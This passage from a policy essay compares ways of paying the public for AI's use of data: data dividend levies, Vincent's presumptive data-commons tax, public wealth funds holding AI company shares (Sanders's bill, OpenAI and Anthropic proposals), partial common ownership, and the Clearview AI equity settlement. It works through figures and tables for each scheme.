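| 10% of the price | $27 | $91 billion | $24 | $83 billion |
| 100% of the price | $147 | $50 billion | $74 | $25 billion |
| $0.001 per word | $279 | $5 billion | $14 | $0.3 billion |

The proposed fee can therefore deliver the promised couple of hundred dollars, but it would eliminate 95% of the companies' sales. If customers are more sensitive to price, the fee would pay out less than a 10% levy. The second case may be more realistic, because customers could switch to exempt small providers or run a free model on their own computers, where the words would be hard to count.

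A levy of around 10% seems bearable, since many countries already tax most goods at a higher rate. It would pay each resident about $25 a year. Raising the dividend to $200 at the same rate would require the AI industry's US sales to reach roughly $700 billion.

Recipients would also pay much of that $25 themselves through higher prices, a problem the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, raises in *Data Dividend Proposals Would Leave Consumers as the Ones Who Pay*. If companies pass on the whole levy and all their customers are American, the average resident gets back what they paid in higher prices, minus administrative costs. Light users of AI gain at the expense of heavy users. That may be a fair way to share the benefits of AI, but the companies wouldn't be paying the public for its data.

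### The 2021 plan for California

Newsom's speech also prompted a group of researchers, including the computer scientist Nick Vincent, to work out what a state dividend could look like. In 2021 the Berggruen Institute, a think tank, published their plan as *A Data Dividend that Works*, which would not have paid individuals directly.

The California Data Dividends Working Group argued in an earlier draft, *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020), that data is valuable mainly in bulk. The group said people should therefore think of "our data" instead of "my data", and that the money should go to public goods such as education and public wifi.

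The main tax would depend on how many Californians' data a company stored. The state would divide companies into brackets by number of users and tax the revenue each one earned in California. A car dealer with a customer list would owe nothing, while a large social network would owe a lot. The group chose revenue over profit because companies that need a lot of data often give up profits to grow. Taxing revenue avoids this weakness of the profit-based plan in Anthropic's 2021 memo.

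As a rough guide, the working paper assumed that the tax would raise $1.31 billion a year, a tenth of what the state collected in corporate tax. That is about $33 per Californian if divided equally. The group thought this was too little to reduce inequality. It also worried that the cheques would be so popular that in a recession, when the tax would raise less, legislators might cut school funding to keep paying them.

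The sum is small for public projects too. One of the group's preferred uses was "baby bonds", savings accounts that the state opens for children at birth. The working paper cites an estimate that closing the racial wealth gap would take $50,000 to $60,000 for each child in the poorest quarter of families. At $55,000 each, $1.31 billion would pay for about 24,000 accounts a year in a state where around 400,000 children are born each year.

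The group also rejected paying people according to the value of their data, partly because nobody could measure that value reliably. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) had already given another reason against such payments, finding in a simulation that they could end up concentrated among a few people and unequal between demographic groups.

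Counting users made sense for Facebook, whose users supply most of its data. It works badly for a company that trains a language model on the public web, because most of the people who wrote the text have no account with it. A start-up with few customers could train on as much public writing as Google does.

### Vincent's presumptive tax

In June 2026, in response to Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public ownership stake in large AI companies, Vincent (2026) proposed replacing the user count with a presumption. Tax authorities would assume that a highly capable, profitable AI system owes much of its value to the "data commons", his term for everything from Wikipedia and open-source code to public posts and records of what people click on. His reason is that every powerful AI system so far has depended on huge amounts of data. A company could lower its tax by showing that its model's abilities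 came from data it had acquired fairly, for instance under licence.

The tax applies to "rents", roughly the profits beyond what a company would need to stay in business. Vincent gives the example of a system that earns $10 billion a year in rents. If the law presumes that half of this comes from the commons, the taxable amount is $5 billion. If the company then shows that half of the data contribution behind the model's abilities came from licensed or similarly governed sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. As a formula:

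tax = r × R × p × (1 − e)

R is the rents, p is the share presumed to come from the commons, e is the fraction of the data contribution that the company can account for, and r is the tax rate. Vincent doesn't choose a rate. At a rate of 20%, the company in the example would owe $1 billion without evidence and $500 million with it.

To earn the reduction, a company would list its data sources and how it acquired each one, with proof. It would report how much it used each source in training, including how often it repeated the material. Then it would run experiments to show that each source mattered, such as training smaller models on different mixtures of data. Independent auditors would judge the evidence, and the company would have to provide more of it for more capable models.

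### Why only one of these taxes rewards disclosure

In Vincent's example, a company that accounts for one more percentage point of its data saves $10 million a year at a 20% tax rate, so it has a reason to spend up to that much on licences, records and experiments. A company that discloses nothing pays the full tax, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, the only party that knows what went into the model.

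Schneier and Raghavan's levy gives companies no incentive to disclose their training data, because the fee is the same whatever they reveal, and publishing a list of sources could invite lawsuits. The only exemption is for products that use only private data whose creators explicitly granted AI rights when they created it. A company that licensed 99% of its training text would therefore pay the same fee as one that licensed none. Licensing a 2010 novel today wouldn't help a company qualify, even if the novelist were paid generously.

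Vincent's tax rewards companies for disclosing only the data that makes them look good. A developer that had trained on pirated books would probably rather leave that part of the model unexplained and pay the tax than list them. Auditors would learn how much was missing, but they couldn't identify it.

Companies can also manipulate the experiments. Suppose a company licenses one of two near-duplicate encyclopedias and scrapes the other. The licensed one seems worthless if the company removes it first, but essential if the company removes it second. A company that designs its own tests will remove the scraped one first, so auditors would need a rule for overlapping sources.

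A tax reduction for licensed data would also lead to more licensing deals, but the money from these deals often goes only to a publisher or platform. Vincent asks for proof of "fair acquisition", so an auditor would have to decide whether buying Reddit posts from Reddit is fair to the people who wrote them.

Vincent acknowledges that someone has to decide which systems the tax covers, that measuring capability is hard, and that the scheme fails if the industry captures its auditors. Supporters of a dividend may also not like that if every company licensed all its data, the tax would raise almost nothing, and people with nothing to license would receive no dividend. Vincent would count that as a success, because contributors would be earning money through a market in which they had collective bargaining power.

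### Contributors abroad and unequal contributions

Several readers of Schneier's blog objected that models learn from the whole world's writing, while only Americans would get the dividend. Raghavan and Schneier reply that American data is the most valuable for models used in America, and that other countries can charge their own fees, just as they charge their own sales taxes. Another blogger, responding to *The AI Dividend*, argues that the fee applies at the wrong point, since the companies infringed people's rights when they scraped the data, not when someone later used a chatbot.

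A fee on AI use works for France or Japan. It does little for a country whose people have written a lot online but rarely pay for AI, because it raises money where the customers are rather than where the data came from. Vincent would prefer a single global fund, but thinks it more realistic for countries to run their own funds and agree by treaty to give part of the money to shared resources.

Equal shares also give a novelist with 20 books the same $25 as someone who has never posted anything. Schneier and Raghavan reply that nobody can trace which words came from whom, and that paying by the word would encourage people to produce "endless drivel", perhaps with AI. That is a good reason not to pay by volume, but it answers the objection about the novelist only if the dividend pays for common knowledge and authors can still seek payment for their books under copyright. If the dividend is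 the only payment, authors give up a copyright claim that other people never had.

### Refusal and consent

A compulsory licence takes away contributors' right to refuse the use of their data. Schneier and Raghavan treat this right as already lost, since generative AI uses everyone's data "whether we like it or not". But the fact that companies have done this is not an argument for making it lawful. The licence also costs contributors money, because it ends their power to withhold their data as a group and leaves Congress to set the price.

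Vincent's tax doesn't give people a veto either. It makes unlicensed data more expensive, but a company that can afford the tax can keep using the data. Both proposals offer only money to someone who wants their photographs removed from a training set.

A further worry is that people will take the payment as consent. Once everyone has received a cheque for their data, a company can tell a court or a newspaper that it has paid the public and that the matter is closed. Accepting the cheque is not evidence of consent, because companies also use the work of people who refuse it. But the payments could still weaken the political case for stronger rights, particularly if people come to depend on the money.

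The law could state that accepting a dividend waives no claims. Schneier and Raghavan would partly do this by leaving copyright disputes to the courts and harms to separate regulation. But the more claims the law preserves, the less the companies get for their fee and the harder they will fight the law.

According to a comment under Schneier's essay, a lawsuit against OpenAI asked the court to set up a fund from a percentage of the company's revenue and distribute "data dividends" from it, as compensation for past and continuing misconduct. Recipients would get much the same payment as under the AI Dividend, but it would be tied to a finding or an allegation that the company had wronged them, and it would not give the company a licence to continue what it was doing.

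California's idea of paying people for permission to sell their information comes closest to real consent, since anyone could refuse. The working group opposed such markets because the people most likely to accept would be those who needed the money. A dividend paid to everyone doesn't put that pressure on the poor, but it doesn't let anyone refuse the use of their data either.

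## Public funds that hold shares in AI companies

A public wealth fund would hold shares in AI companies and pay out part of the return, whereas a levy would give the public part of AI companies' annual sales revenue. The fund's value would depend on what investors expect the companies to earn, so it could grow much larger than a levy but could also shrink quickly. Shares may also come with voting rights, which a levy does not provide.

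### From individual contributors to the whole public

RadicalxChange thinks that complaints about the use of particular works, such as a novelist's books, to train a model justify giving equity to contributors. It argues for giving equity to everyone on the broader grounds that society bears the risks of AI without sharing the profits, and that a few private owners may not put the technology to its best use.

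A public fund that treats everyone as a contributor, as a data dividend also does, doesn't need to measure what each person supplied. It also covers people whom copyright would miss, such as a call-centre worker who has published nothing and loses her job to a chatbot. But these arguments don't determine how large the public's share should be, and they also apply to people in other countries. Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate on June 1, 2026 that AI is "built on the collective knowledge of humanity", as Thomson Reuters reported, but the fund he proposes would pay only Americans.

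RadicalxChange opposes giving shares directly to citizens, though that would be the simplest way to make everyone an owner, because when Russia did this with state enterprises in the 1990s, well-connected buyers soon acquired the shares cheaply. A public fund avoids that outcome because individuals can't sell the shares. But it also gives a few managers control of a very large block of shares, and RadicalxChange accepts that such funds become less trustworthy as they grow.

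### The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act

Sanders's bill, released in June 2026, would require any AI company with more than $200 million in annual sales to pay a single tax in shares, giving the public half of the company (Roll Call, 2026). PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* adds that the threshold applies to AI sales, and that the bill covers AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure and advanced robotics. A company with other businesses would have to separate them so that the public got a stake only in the AI part.

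That list includes companies that the argument about collective knowledge doesn't cover. A company that rents out data centres, for example, has not trained a model on anyone's writing. Its rent may come from companies that have, but so may the income of the power station that supplies its electricity.

To give the public half its stock by issuing new shares, a company with 100 million shares has to issue another 100 million. A founder who held 10% is left with 5%, and the company receives no cash. Without a rule against dilution, later share issues would shrink the public's stake too.

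An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The Online Citizen's *Sanders introduces bill for 50% tax on largest AI firms* (2026) reports that the commission would have seven members and hold voting shares. Sanders wants control as well as income, and says the public must be able to slow AI down. A commission with half the votes in every large American developer might be able to slow them all at once, so that none would fall behind the others, but it would have no such power over Chinese developers.

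Critics quoted by The Center Square say the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad. A one-time tax on existing shares discourages future work less than a yearly tax would, but only if investors believe it won't be repeated, and they may not. If the tax also applies to companies that cross the threshold later, a start-up whose sales grow from $190 million to $210 million would lose half its equity, which gives it a strong reason to stop growing or to split in two.

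Opponents would probably challenge the tax in court as well. The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population, and judges might decide that a tax on shares is direct. According to Roll Call, the bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress.

### What the fund would pay

Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion in total. The Center Square reports that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. A 5% annual payout would be enough, since it would divide $350 billion among about 340 million residents. The table applies the same payout rate to other cases.

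| Public stake | Value | Yearly payout | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of companies worth $14 trillion | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,029 |
| The same stake after valuations halve | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $515 |
| 5% of companies worth $14 trillion | $700 billion | $35 billion | $103 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $1.6 trillion | $80 billion | $4 billion | $12 |

Valuations can change sharply within days. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. They opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*), and ended the following day at $88.91 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). A dividend based on the share price would have fallen by a fifth between those two prices. Alaska's Permanent Fund limits this problem by basing its yearly payout on an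 average of its value over several years, and an AI fund could do the same. Averaging delays a fall in the dividend but doesn't prevent one if prices stay low.

The source of the cash is less clear. At a valuation of $1.6 trillion, half of Anthropic is worth $800 billion, and 5% of that is $40 billion a year. Anthropic would have to pay $80 billion a year in dividends to provide this, because the other owners would receive the same amount per share. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion.

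The fund would therefore have to sell shares. Selling 5% of its holding every year would reduce the public's stake from 50% to 30% in ten years, and its share of the votes would fall too. The sales would also push prices down. Anthropic's offering, the biggest ever, came to nearly $120 billion together with the private sale alongside it, and the fund would need to sell about three times that amount every year.

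Roll Call reports that the bill's fund would pay for education, health care and housing as well as the dividend. If the dividend takes the full 5%, the fund would have to sell shares even faster to pay for the rest.

### OpenAI's proposal and a stake for the US government

Two months before the Sanders bill, OpenAI published its own proposal for a public wealth fund. The fund would give citizens "a stake in AI-driven economic growth" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). AI companies would supply some of the starting money, and a national manager would invest it in AI companies and other businesses.

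Spreading the money this way makes the dividend safer. If AI companies make up a fifth of the fund and their shares halve, the fund loses 10% of its value, while Sanders's fund would lose 50%. But it also gains less if AI companies end up taking most of the profits in the economy, the outcome that worries many supporters of a public stake.

If taxpayers supply the rest of the fund's starting money, the public is buying shares at the market price, as any investor can, and the companies give up nothing for the data they used. OpenAI offered the fund as a starting point for discussion, so the proposal does not commit OpenAI or anyone else. By June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses to its wider set of policy ideas, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

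In July 2026 the press reported talks about a 5% stake for the US government. When the government holds shares directly rather than through a public fund, any income normally goes into the general budget, where nobody can trace it to the use of data, and the officials who manage the shares answer to the president.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on October 18, committed 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. Anthropic says the fund could, for example, help workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, and rules out using the shares for lobbying or political donations.

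The further steps could raise the fund's stake well above the initial 5%. If each step is a 50% increase over the previous one, a company that grows tenfold passes five steps, and the fund's stake can reach 15%. If each step is instead 50% of the original baseline, the company passes 18 steps, and the stake can reach 41%. But the board can decline to add anything at any step, so only the initial 5% is fixed.

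A limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic would hold the shares. Anthropic chose this form over a charity because it makes switching between kinds of giving easier. Outsiders have less protection, however, because the company answers to Anthropic, whereas a state attorney general can take a US charity to court if it stops serving charitable purposes. Nobody outside Anthropic gains anything while the company holds the shares, and the other shareholders bear the cost only when it gives shares away or sells them.

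As of October 21, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges would together commit about 20% of its shares to public benefit. Those pledges include the founders' promise to give away 80% of their wealth.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. Experts interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) said the company still has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce this duty, so authors and displaced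 workers can't sue merely because the company's conduct affects them.

Anthropic's internal memo of 2021 called for contributors' equity to become a legal right. The 2026 fund may pay some of the same people, but the payments would be gifts, and Anthropic could choose to spend the money on something else.

### Who votes and who chooses the beneficiaries

| Arrangement | Who votes the shares | Who chooses the beneficiaries |
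|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | A seven-member commission | Congress, with a dividend for every American |
| OpenAI's proposed fund | The fund's managers, on terms set by legislators | Legislators; OpenAI suggests all citizens |
| A stake held by the US government | The administration, unless the deal prevents it | Congress, through the budget |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Probably nobody while Anthropic's subsidiary holds them | Anthropic, or whoever it appoints |

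The entry for Anthropic's votes follows from a general rule in Delaware that a company can't vote its own shares, including those it holds through a corporation it controls. Without the rule, managers could vote the company's own stock to keep themselves in power.

Even a very large holding may bring less control than its size suggests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before listing, describes several classes of shares:

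- Class A shares, which the public can buy, have one vote each.
- Class N shares have the same claim on profits but generally no vote. Business partners hold most of them.
- A single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven founders, has 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits.
- Class T shares belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. They elect a majority of the board and have no claim on profits.

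Zinner explains that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company anyway, because they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

If Anthropic issued enough new Class A shares to give Sanders's fund half of the company, the fund would hold about 58% of Class A, because Amazon and Google own 28% of the existing shares, all Class N. But Class A has only 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund would have about 29% of that vote. The founders could still outvote it on every director whom shareholders elect. A law that gave the public half of the equity would also have to override charters like this one to give it half of the control.

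Votes may matter more to the public than to Amazon and Google, which accepted Anthropic shares without a general vote but also supply the company with computing power. Zinner describes contracts that give suppliers rights over when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. A member of the public with a non-voting share has no such contract.

### Partial common ownership

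RadicalxChange has also proposed partial common ownership, a way for the public to own AI models without buying shares in the companies. A developer would set its own price for any model above a certain level of capability and pay a public fund a percentage of that price each year. The developer would also have to sell the model to anyone who offered that price. A low price would reduce the yearly payment but let someone else buy the model cheaply.

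For example, suppose a model is worth $100 billion to its developer and the fee is 10% a year. An honest price costs the developer $10 billion in fees. If it names $50 billion instead, it saves $5 billion, but it loses $50 billion if a buyer takes the model. Naming the low price pays off only if the chance of a sale that year is below 10%. In general, for a price that is too low by an amount *d*:

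gain from underpricing = (fee rate × d) − (chance of a sale × d)

Developers therefore set honest prices only if they could really be forced to sell. RadicalxChange argues that the government could be the only permitted buyer, as it was under a similar system for land in Taiwan from 1954 to 1977. The government would need the money and the will to buy. If developers believed that it would never spend $50 billion on a model, they could name a price close to zero and pay almost nothing.

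In the fuller version, a public trust owns the model permanently and licenses it to operators that have passed a safety review. Each operator sets a price on its licence, and any other approved operator can take over the licence by paying that price. RadicalxChange believes this would move each model to whoever can use it best while sharing the gains.

It raises doubts about applying the idea to frontier AI, the most capable models. The highest bidder for land is usually the person who will use it most productively, but the highest bidder for a frontier model is the company that can make the most money from it, and the public may want to restrain that. RadicalxChange answers that democratic institutions would decide which uses to permit, and operators would compete only within those limits. This is reasonable but assumes that effective regulation already exists. The public fund would also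 earn more when operators set higher prices, and it would lose income whenever regulators narrowed the permitted uses.

Models also differ from land in that a developer forced to hand one over could secretly keep a copy or train a similar one with the same staff. A frontier model may lose most of its value within a year as better ones appear, so a slow government purchase would deliver an outdated model. Each transfer would also give thieves another chance to steal the weights. RadicalxChange thinks public equity would be easiest to start in the state-led AI programmes of middle-sized countries, since taxpayers there are already the investors.

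### When the regulator is also an owner

A government with shares in an AI company loses money when it makes a rule that reduces the company's profits. Officials might therefore delay a safety test or approve a model they would otherwise have held back. This could happen without corruption, because a finance ministry that counts on $350 billion a year will object to anything that threatens that income. US states similarly acquired a financial interest in cigarette sales once they received tobacco settlement money.

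One reply from supporters of public funds is that independent managers could hold the shares, as they would under Sanders's bill. This would stop ministers from giving the companies direct orders. But legislators and regulators write the safety rules, and they would still know that the dividend depends on the companies' profits.

Non-voting shares have a similar limitation. They protect the company from political interference, which is a real worry if a president can choose its directors, but they still give the government a financial interest that might weaken regulation. They also remove the control that Sanders wants.

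A better reply is that governments already have this conflict. The federal government taxes corporate profits at 21%, so it already loses 21 cents for each dollar of taxable profit that a regulation destroys, and it regulates companies all the same. Shares increase that interest by an amount that depends on the size of the stake. If *t* is the tax rate and *s* is the government's share of the company:

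government's part of each extra dollar of profit = t + s × (1 − t)

Without shares, a rule that costs a company $10 billion in profit costs the government $2.1 billion in tax. With a 5% stake, the government loses about $2.5 billion, and with a 50% stake, about $6 billion. A 5% stake therefore adds less than a fifth to the government's existing financial interest in the company's profits, while the 50% stake in Sanders's fund would almost triple it. This comparison somewhat understates how much a small stake adds, because companies with past losses often pay little tax for years, and during that time the shares would be most of what the government has to lose.

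Corporate tax also applies to every company. If customers leave one AI developer for an equally profitable American rival, tax revenue stays about the same. A government that owns 5% of only the first developer loses from the switch, so it has a reason to favour that company when it awards contracts or grants export licences. A fund that owned half of every large developer would have no reason to favour one over another, but it would still have a reason to protect them all from price wars and from small competitors in which it held no shares.

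Few voters know how much corporate tax a particular company pays, but everyone would notice if their $1,000 dividend cheque fell to $500. Politicians therefore find it harder to put a dividend at risk than ordinary tax revenue.

Public ownership could also make AI companies more cautious. A private shareholder receives a share of a company's profits but bears very little of the harm it does to others. A government has to deal with unemployment, fraud and accidents, so it has reasons to vote for caution that a private investor lacks. Whether it would do so depends on how soon the harm appears, since dividends arrive every year, while a disaster might not happen until after the next election, if at all.

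### How the US government has handled its recent stakes

The US government has begun taking stakes in companies outside AI development, on very different terms. In August 2025 it agreed to acquire about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was due to receive as grants. Intel said the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. On paper, this is close to the non-voting stake that supporters of public funds recommend.

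The deal's formal terms don't capture all of the government's influence over Intel. Two weeks before the deal, President Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. The two then met, after which the chief executive stayed on and the government received its shares. A president who can put that much pressure on a company when the government owns none of it may not need votes to influence it, and a promise to vote with the board does little to limit such pressure.

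The Defense Department's deal with MP Materials, which mines and processes rare earth metals, mixed the government's roles more openly, making it both a part owner of the company and a protector of the company's income. In July 2025 the department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock, which would make it the largest shareholder, and guaranteed a minimum price for the company's main product for ten years. This arrangement may make sense for a mineral that the military needs, but a similar deal with an AI developer would give the government a direct reason to keep the developer's sales high.

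The U.S. government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025. The share carries no claim on profits, but it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as closing plants or moving jobs abroad. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected.

A golden share in an AI company could let the government block the release of a dangerous model without giving it any income to protect, which would avoid most of the conflict described above. But it would pay nothing to the public, and the president could use the veto to save jobs or punish critics as easily as to prevent harm. None of the three deals created a fund for citizens or let them choose who would vote on their behalf.

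## Court settlements paid in a company's own equity

A public wealth fund needs either a new law or a company willing to give away shares. People who think a company has wronged them can instead sue it, and if it can't afford to pay them, they may accept a stake in the company. This is an equity settlement, or "future stakes settlement", a term coined by the lawyer Jay Edelson. The main example is the settlement of the class action against Clearview AI. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed its terms in *In re: Clearview AI* (July 13, 2026), in an opinion by Judge Hamilton.

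### The case against Clearview

Clearview, founded in 2017, runs a search engine for faces. It copied photographs from social media and other public websites, and its software turned the geometry of each face into a set of measurements called a facial vector. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from, which can reveal the person's name, friends, politics and religion. The database held about 3 billion images when the New York Times exposed the company in January 2020, and 50 billion by June 2024.

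Deleting a person from this database is far easier than removing a book from a language model, because Clearview stores the photographs and vectors themselves. The plaintiffs asked the court for deletion, an end to further collection, and money.

Their legal claims varied greatly in strength. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's facial measurements. People can claim $1,000 if a company breaks this rule carelessly, or $5,000 if it does so recklessly or on purpose. Residents of California, New York and Virginia relied mostly on older laws about using a person's name or picture. Everyone else had only a claim for unjust enrichment, the principle that a company should hand over money it made unfairly at someone else's expense.

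The Illinois claims alone could have bankrupted Clearview. If all of the state's 12.7 million residents had been in the database and each had won $1,000, the company would have owed $12.7 billion, more than 50 times what it was worth.

### Why the class accepted a stake

The first settlement talks, in 2022, failed because the plaintiffs wanted a large cash payment. Clearview depended on investors and government contracts. That money dried up during the lawsuit, according to *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, the March 2025 ruling in which the Northern District of Illinois approved the eventual settlement. Some of Clearview's lenders also had a security interest in its technology. If Clearview went bankrupt, they would be paid first, and the class might get nothing even if it had won at trial.

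In 2023 the two sides returned to the mediator, retired federal judge Wayne Andersen, and agreed from the outset that the class would need a stake in the company. They argued for more than six months over the size of the stake before settling on 23%. Andersen said it had to be large enough to pay the class adequately without scaring off the investors Clearview needed.

None of the eight people who had originally represented the class agreed to the settlement. According to the lead lawyers, the representatives' own attorneys had instead wanted to seek an injunction without damages, keep litigating to the end even if it bankrupted Clearview, or sue Clearview's customers. The lead lawyers found four new representatives who would accept the deal.

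### How the stake would pay out

The class would have had a right to cash equal to the value of 23% of Clearview's stock as of September 6, 2023, payable if the company went public, merged or was sold. It would not have received actual shares or votes, and later share issues would have diluted its stake just as they diluted the founders' shares.

Since Clearview might never be listed or sold, the deal gave a settlement master, the retired magistrate judge Sidney Schenkier, two other ways to raise money. He could sell the stake to an outside buyer at a commercially reasonable price. Or, until September 30, 2027, he could demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the court's final approval. He could inspect the company's books and interview its managers twice a year, and he had a legal duty to act in the class's interests.

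Clearview's estimated value in January 2024 was $225 million, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. The cash demand was probably worth much less. Final approval came on March 20, 2025, so the revenue period would have lasted about two and a half years. Clearview would have needed about $120 million a year in revenue for 17% of the total to reach $51.75 million. With a hypothetical $20 million a year in revenue, the cash demand would be worth $8.6 million.

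In that case Schenkier would have faced a difficult choice in September 2027. Turning down $8.6 million for a chance at $51.75 million makes sense only if the chance is better than about one in six. Clearview and the class argued on appeal that the class could end up with nothing only if he ignored his duties and gambled on a sale. The Seventh Circuit thought he probably should take the cash just before the deadline if nothing else had happened by then. The value of the cash demand therefore matters, but the district judge had never looked at Clearview's revenue statements. Hamilton wrote that the judge must review them if the parties return with a similar deal.

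### What one person might receive

The lawyers would have taken 39.1% of whatever the stake raised. At the $225 million valuation, that would have left about $31.5 million for the class. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of this fund, each resident of California, New York or Virginia five, and every other class member one.

The settlement administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims. The amount per person also depends on where the claimants live. The court's ruling does not include that breakdown, so the table below is based on two guesses. In the first, the number of claims from each state is proportional to its population. In the second, half the claims come from Illinois, where people had the most to gain, a quarter from the other three states, and a quarter from the rest of the country.

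| Valid claims | Where claimants live | Illinois | California, New York, Virginia | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | In line with population | $2,300 | $1,100 | $230 |
| 125,000 | In line with population | $1,200 | $590 | $120 |
| 65,000 | Half in Illinois | $750 | $370 | $75 |
| 125,000 | Half in Illinois | $390 | $190 | $39 |

If the fund received only the $8.6 million from the illustrative cash demand, these amounts would fall by five-sixths, and someone in Ohio would get between $6 and $38.

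The sums are this large only because so few people claimed. The class included nearly everyone in the US whose face had appeared online, and if 300 million people had shared the $31.5 million, the average payment would have been about 10 cents. Clearview didn't know the names of the people in its database, so the administrator had to reach them through online advertisements and press releases. The administrator estimated that 70% of American adults saw a notice. The district court took the low numbers of exclusion requests (1,008) and objections (16) as a sign that the class was content. That seems like weak evidence, because most people's only notice was a banner advertisement they may not have read.

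### Giving up an injunction

The settlement placed no new limits on Clearview's business. The company could keep collecting photographs, and it didn't have to delete any or let people remove themselves. Class members would give up their claims over the images already in the database.

Clearview was already under some limits from its 2022 settlement of a separate Illinois lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It had agreed never again to give private companies access to the database except in compliance with the Illinois law, which left it with government customers. It also had to let Illinois residents opt out and not work with Illinois government agencies for five years, a ban that should end in 2027. The class's lawyers argued that any further injunction under the Illinois law would add nothing. This is a fair point about Illinois, but the existing limits do little for someone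 in Ohio whose local police use Clearview.

Liu (2024), in *Objections of Class Members Weissman and Claypool*, objected to the deal on behalf of two members of the nationwide class. The plaintiffs had sued to stop Clearview from collecting and selling their biometric data, but under the deal their compensation would grow if Clearview did so more successfully. Liu, a lawyer at the consumer group Public Citizen, compared the deal to settlements that pay customers in coupons, which courts distrust because people must do business again with the company that harmed them. She thought this deal was worse because its value came from the conduct that the lawsuit had challenged. Another objector, Lee, told the court, "I want the bad behavior to be stopped", and said she didn't care if Clearview went bankrupt.

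Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia opposed the settlement in the district court, arguing that the stake would not "redirect the company's moral compass". A bipartisan coalition backed the objectors again on appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that the states called the deal inherently unfair without an injunction and said it should at least let everyone in the country opt out. According to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*, they also argued that class members might get no money, citing the mediator's description of Clearview's precarious finances. That argument is in some tension with their earlier suggestion in the district court that Clearview might be able to afford a cash settlement.

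The objectors found it harder to say what Clearview should have offered instead. At the hearing in January 2026, the judges pressed their lawyer for an alternative that the objectors would consider fair, given the risk of bankruptcy (Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. Weighs 'Unprecedented' Clearview AI Privacy Deal*). The states' nationwide opt-out was probably the best alternative. Clearview would have given up little. If as many people had opted out as were expected to file claims, its database would have lost fewer than one American in 2,500. The opt-out would still have given people like Lee some of what they wanted.

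The Seventh Circuit called the objection about profiting from the invasion of privacy "thoughtful" but rejected it. The court said the objection's weight depended on the strength of the underlying privacy claims, and the objectors had not identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. Clearview had extended its opt-out to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new privacy laws required it. In the court's view, legislatures should decide whether Clearview's business should exist at all. An injunction would almost certainly have required a trial, which the class might have lost and which might have used up the company's money.

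The court's reply is narrow. It held that people with weak claims to an injunction can reasonably trade them for money. It did not deny that the class would profit from more surveillance, and it left open how much that objection might matter in other cases. If a company were clearly still breaking the law, this reasoning would be a much weaker defense of a settlement that paid victims out of the proceeds.

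An equity settlement also makes an injunction less likely. Restricting the company's business lowers the value of the stake, so class members lose money on each restriction they win, as do lawyers who are paid a percentage of the settlement. In a cash settlement the sum is fixed, so class members lose nothing if the company later has to close part of its business.

Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview is fighting a fine from the UK's data protection regulator and has argued that an order to delete data could end its business. If Clearview is right, a British order protecting people's privacy could make worthless the equity meant to compensate Americans who sued over the same practice.

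### Why the appeals court vacated the deal

The Seventh Circuit did not object in principle to paying a class in equity. It said that any such deal involves uncertainty, and that the value in this case could rise as well as fall. In 2002 the same court had approved a settlement that gave landowners along a railway line full ownership of a new telecommunications company, even though the company might have failed.

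The court vacated the approval because nobody had separately represented the nationwide class when the stake was divided. All four representatives who supported the deal lived in one of the favoured states. They also belonged to the nationwide class, but that didn't solve the problem, because they had nothing to gain from a larger payment to people elsewhere. If claims are proportional to population, giving those people two shares each instead of one would cut an Illinois representative's payment by about a quarter.

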